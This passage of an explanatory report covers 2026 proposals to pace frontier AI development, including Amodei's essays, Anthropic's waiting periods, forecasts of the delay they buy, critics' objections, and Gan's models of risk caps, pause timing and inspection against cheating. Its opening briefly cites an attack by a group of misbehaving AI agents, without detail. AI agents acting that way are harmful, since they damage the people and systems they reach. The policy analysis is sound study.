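Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of misbehaving agents could do. The essay proposes three steps:

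1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. "Pacing" here means slowing development, not halting it. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Now that researchers can, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

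*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and widen powers to control the pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each new leading model.

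Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment with a response but no test or threshold. It depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, which they have strong reasons not to do.

The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic gave up time that it had not publicly promised to give up, which is some evidence of good faith. But because it had published no threshold, outsiders can't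 check whether it has met its standard before training resumes, or predict when it would delay again.

### How much time the measures gain

Delaying the training of one model delays AI progress by a shorter time, because researchers keep working. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

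The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

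Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of progress, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. But if the results are roughly right, a waiting period would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

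A delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without it. For example, Anthropic could use the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let thieves copy its next model.

### Objections to the companies' plans

Many critics suspect commercial motives behind AI companies' calls to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise discussed a joint voluntary pause with rivals while OpenAI was short of computing power. A leader gains if everyone slows down before the others catch up, and a company without enough computing power to serve its customers loses less by postponing a new model.

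A slowdown can benefit both the public and the company that proposes it, so these motives don't make it a bad idea. But they are a good reason not to let that company write the rule, run the test and judge the result. Amodei partly accepts this in his plan by calling for outside evaluators and legislation.

Anthropic's strategy depends partly on Amodei's belief that a leading company can draw its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in front, Anthropic also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence. They may copy its speed as well as its use of evaluators. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's best safety practices are still far from adequate.

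Others think the companies offer far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop, but after seeing the figure of 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland expects safe superintelligence to need many years of work, and so also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a long international slowdown. Amodei is more optimistic about what a shorter delay could achieve. No if-then rule can settle this disagreement, because the two sides expect different things from safety research.

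Hodak, replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argued that a stricter rule, a ban on training, would need mass surveillance. For now, governments could enforce a limit on the largest training runs by tracking the chips those runs need. Hodak's objection gets stronger as dangerous models take fewer chips to train, because inspectors would then have to watch many more people.

Chinese officials have a reason to distrust Amodei's plan. It combines an appeal for cooperation on safety with strict limits on chip exports to China, so they could see it as a way to preserve an American lead. American officials have a similar worry. Condon reports that in September President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

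### Promising both safety and speed

A government might try to satisfy both sides by promising to cap the danger that companies may create each month and guaranteeing that its own companies will fall no more than a year behind schedule. In the economist Li Gan's model, whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection people get from a month of safety research (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026).

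The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model by the same proportion.

The model measures danger as a monthly rate. If the rate is λ for a whole month, the chance of a catastrophe in that month is 1 − e^(−λ), so the rate can be above 1. The calculation then runs as follows:

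1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would create a danger rate of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.
2. The cap for three leading companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 4.8%.
3. Safety research must therefore divide the danger by 2.82 ÷ 0.0492, or about 57. That takes log₂ 57, or about 5.8, halvings.
4. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total comes to 17.2 months.
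5. Development may last 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12, or 30 months.
6. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the model assumes.

The 2.9 months in step 4 comes from assuming that safety research, with its usual 5% of the computing power, removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month. Raising that share twentyfold speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share: 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74.

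The table shows what happens if safety research is less productive than assumed.

| Productivity, compared with the assumed level | Months per halving | Months for all the halvings | Within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 | 17 | Yes |
| 69% | 4.3 | 25 | Yes |
| 57% | 5.2 | 30 | Barely |
| 50% | 5.9 | 34 | No |

At 57% the government still could not keep both promises in practice, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan therefore tests a plan called "learn, then replay". For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety research. They then develop AI along the original path, a year late. By then their total computing power has quadrupled, so they need only an eighth of it to do what once took half, and the rest goes to safety research.

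This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The threshold is higher than 57% mainly because building a stronger model is also dangerous. This doubles the danger at the end, so the danger must be halved one more time.

At 69%, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the original assumptions. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the total value. That loss is fairly small because later services come from better models and far more computing power. If productivity is as high as assumed, another version of the plan takes seven and a half months of learning and reduces customers' loss to 4.1%.

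The monthly cap alone would allow a total risk far above 8%. If companies created the maximum danger in all 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%. The plan's risk is lower because danger stays far below the cap until near the end. A government that cares about the total risk should therefore cap the total as well as the monthly rate.

The inputs are judgements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the permitted year of delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example assumes that a safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that drop by treating the regime as a one-year pause. The 57% is therefore a share of a number that Gan inferred from forecasters' opinions, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

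The method is still useful because it shows what a government must believe before it makes both promises. In state C of the running table, no amount of safety work done in the period is enough, which in Gan's model means a productivity close to zero. A government that can't rule out state C can't honestly guarantee both a low cap on danger and a short delay. Its rule should then specify in advance which promise it will break if it can't keep both. Keeping to the deadline may let the danger exceed the cap, while keeping to the cap may extend the delay and let a rival catch up.

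### Pausing early or late

Gan also compares pauses that start at different times. If early safety knowledge fully protects later models, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. An early pause works best because it protects people throughout the last three months of full-speed development, when most of the danger occurs.

Bostrom preferred a late pause because researchers can learn more from advanced systems. In Gan's model, a late pause is better only under some conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models, the best start moves to a little after month nine, but the risk is 27% with the later pause and 30% with the early one. On these figures, a government that doesn't know which case holds would lose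 little by pausing early.

### When rivals keep to a pause

A company or country that stops alone may simply let a competitor take the lead. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, which it says don't yet exist.

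*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would require every developer to show, at each of a series of thresholds, that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't specified the threshold or how to pass the check, so the proposal still lacks two of the five parts of a commitment.

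Even a complete agreement needs a way to deter cheating. Suppose a country gains 20 points if it secretly resumes development and succeeds, but loses 10 if its rival finds out in time to respond. Cheating loses points on average if the chance of timely discovery is above two-thirds. If each inspection has a 20% chance of exposing the cheating, five inspections are enough, since 1 − 0.8⁵ is about 67%. A rival that needs to discover the cheating within 12 months must therefore inspect about every ten weeks, and one that has only six months must inspect about every five.

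The longer a pause lasts, the less time there is to respond to a country that breaks it, according to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Chips keep accumulating even when nobody uses them to train stronger models, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the second-placed country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the country's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. If it started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

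Under Gan's rule, both countries can be expected to keep to a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In the example, the pause meets this test for about 19 months. The table shows how other conditions change that limit.

| Conditions | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
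| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Countries of similar strength find it harder to maintain a pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This suggests governments should negotiate before their rivals become equals, though a country that expects to catch up soon may prefer to wait for better terms.

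The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country gains and loses, so they are not a forecast of how the United States and China would behave. The calculation also leaves out the security risk of letting foreign inspectors into data centres. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it matters for long pauses such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice as long as the longest in the table. To make that pause last, the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring, quicker ways to respond, or a limit on the number of new chips.

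Racing also remains a stable outcome in the model. If each government expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone, even when both would prefer a joint pause.
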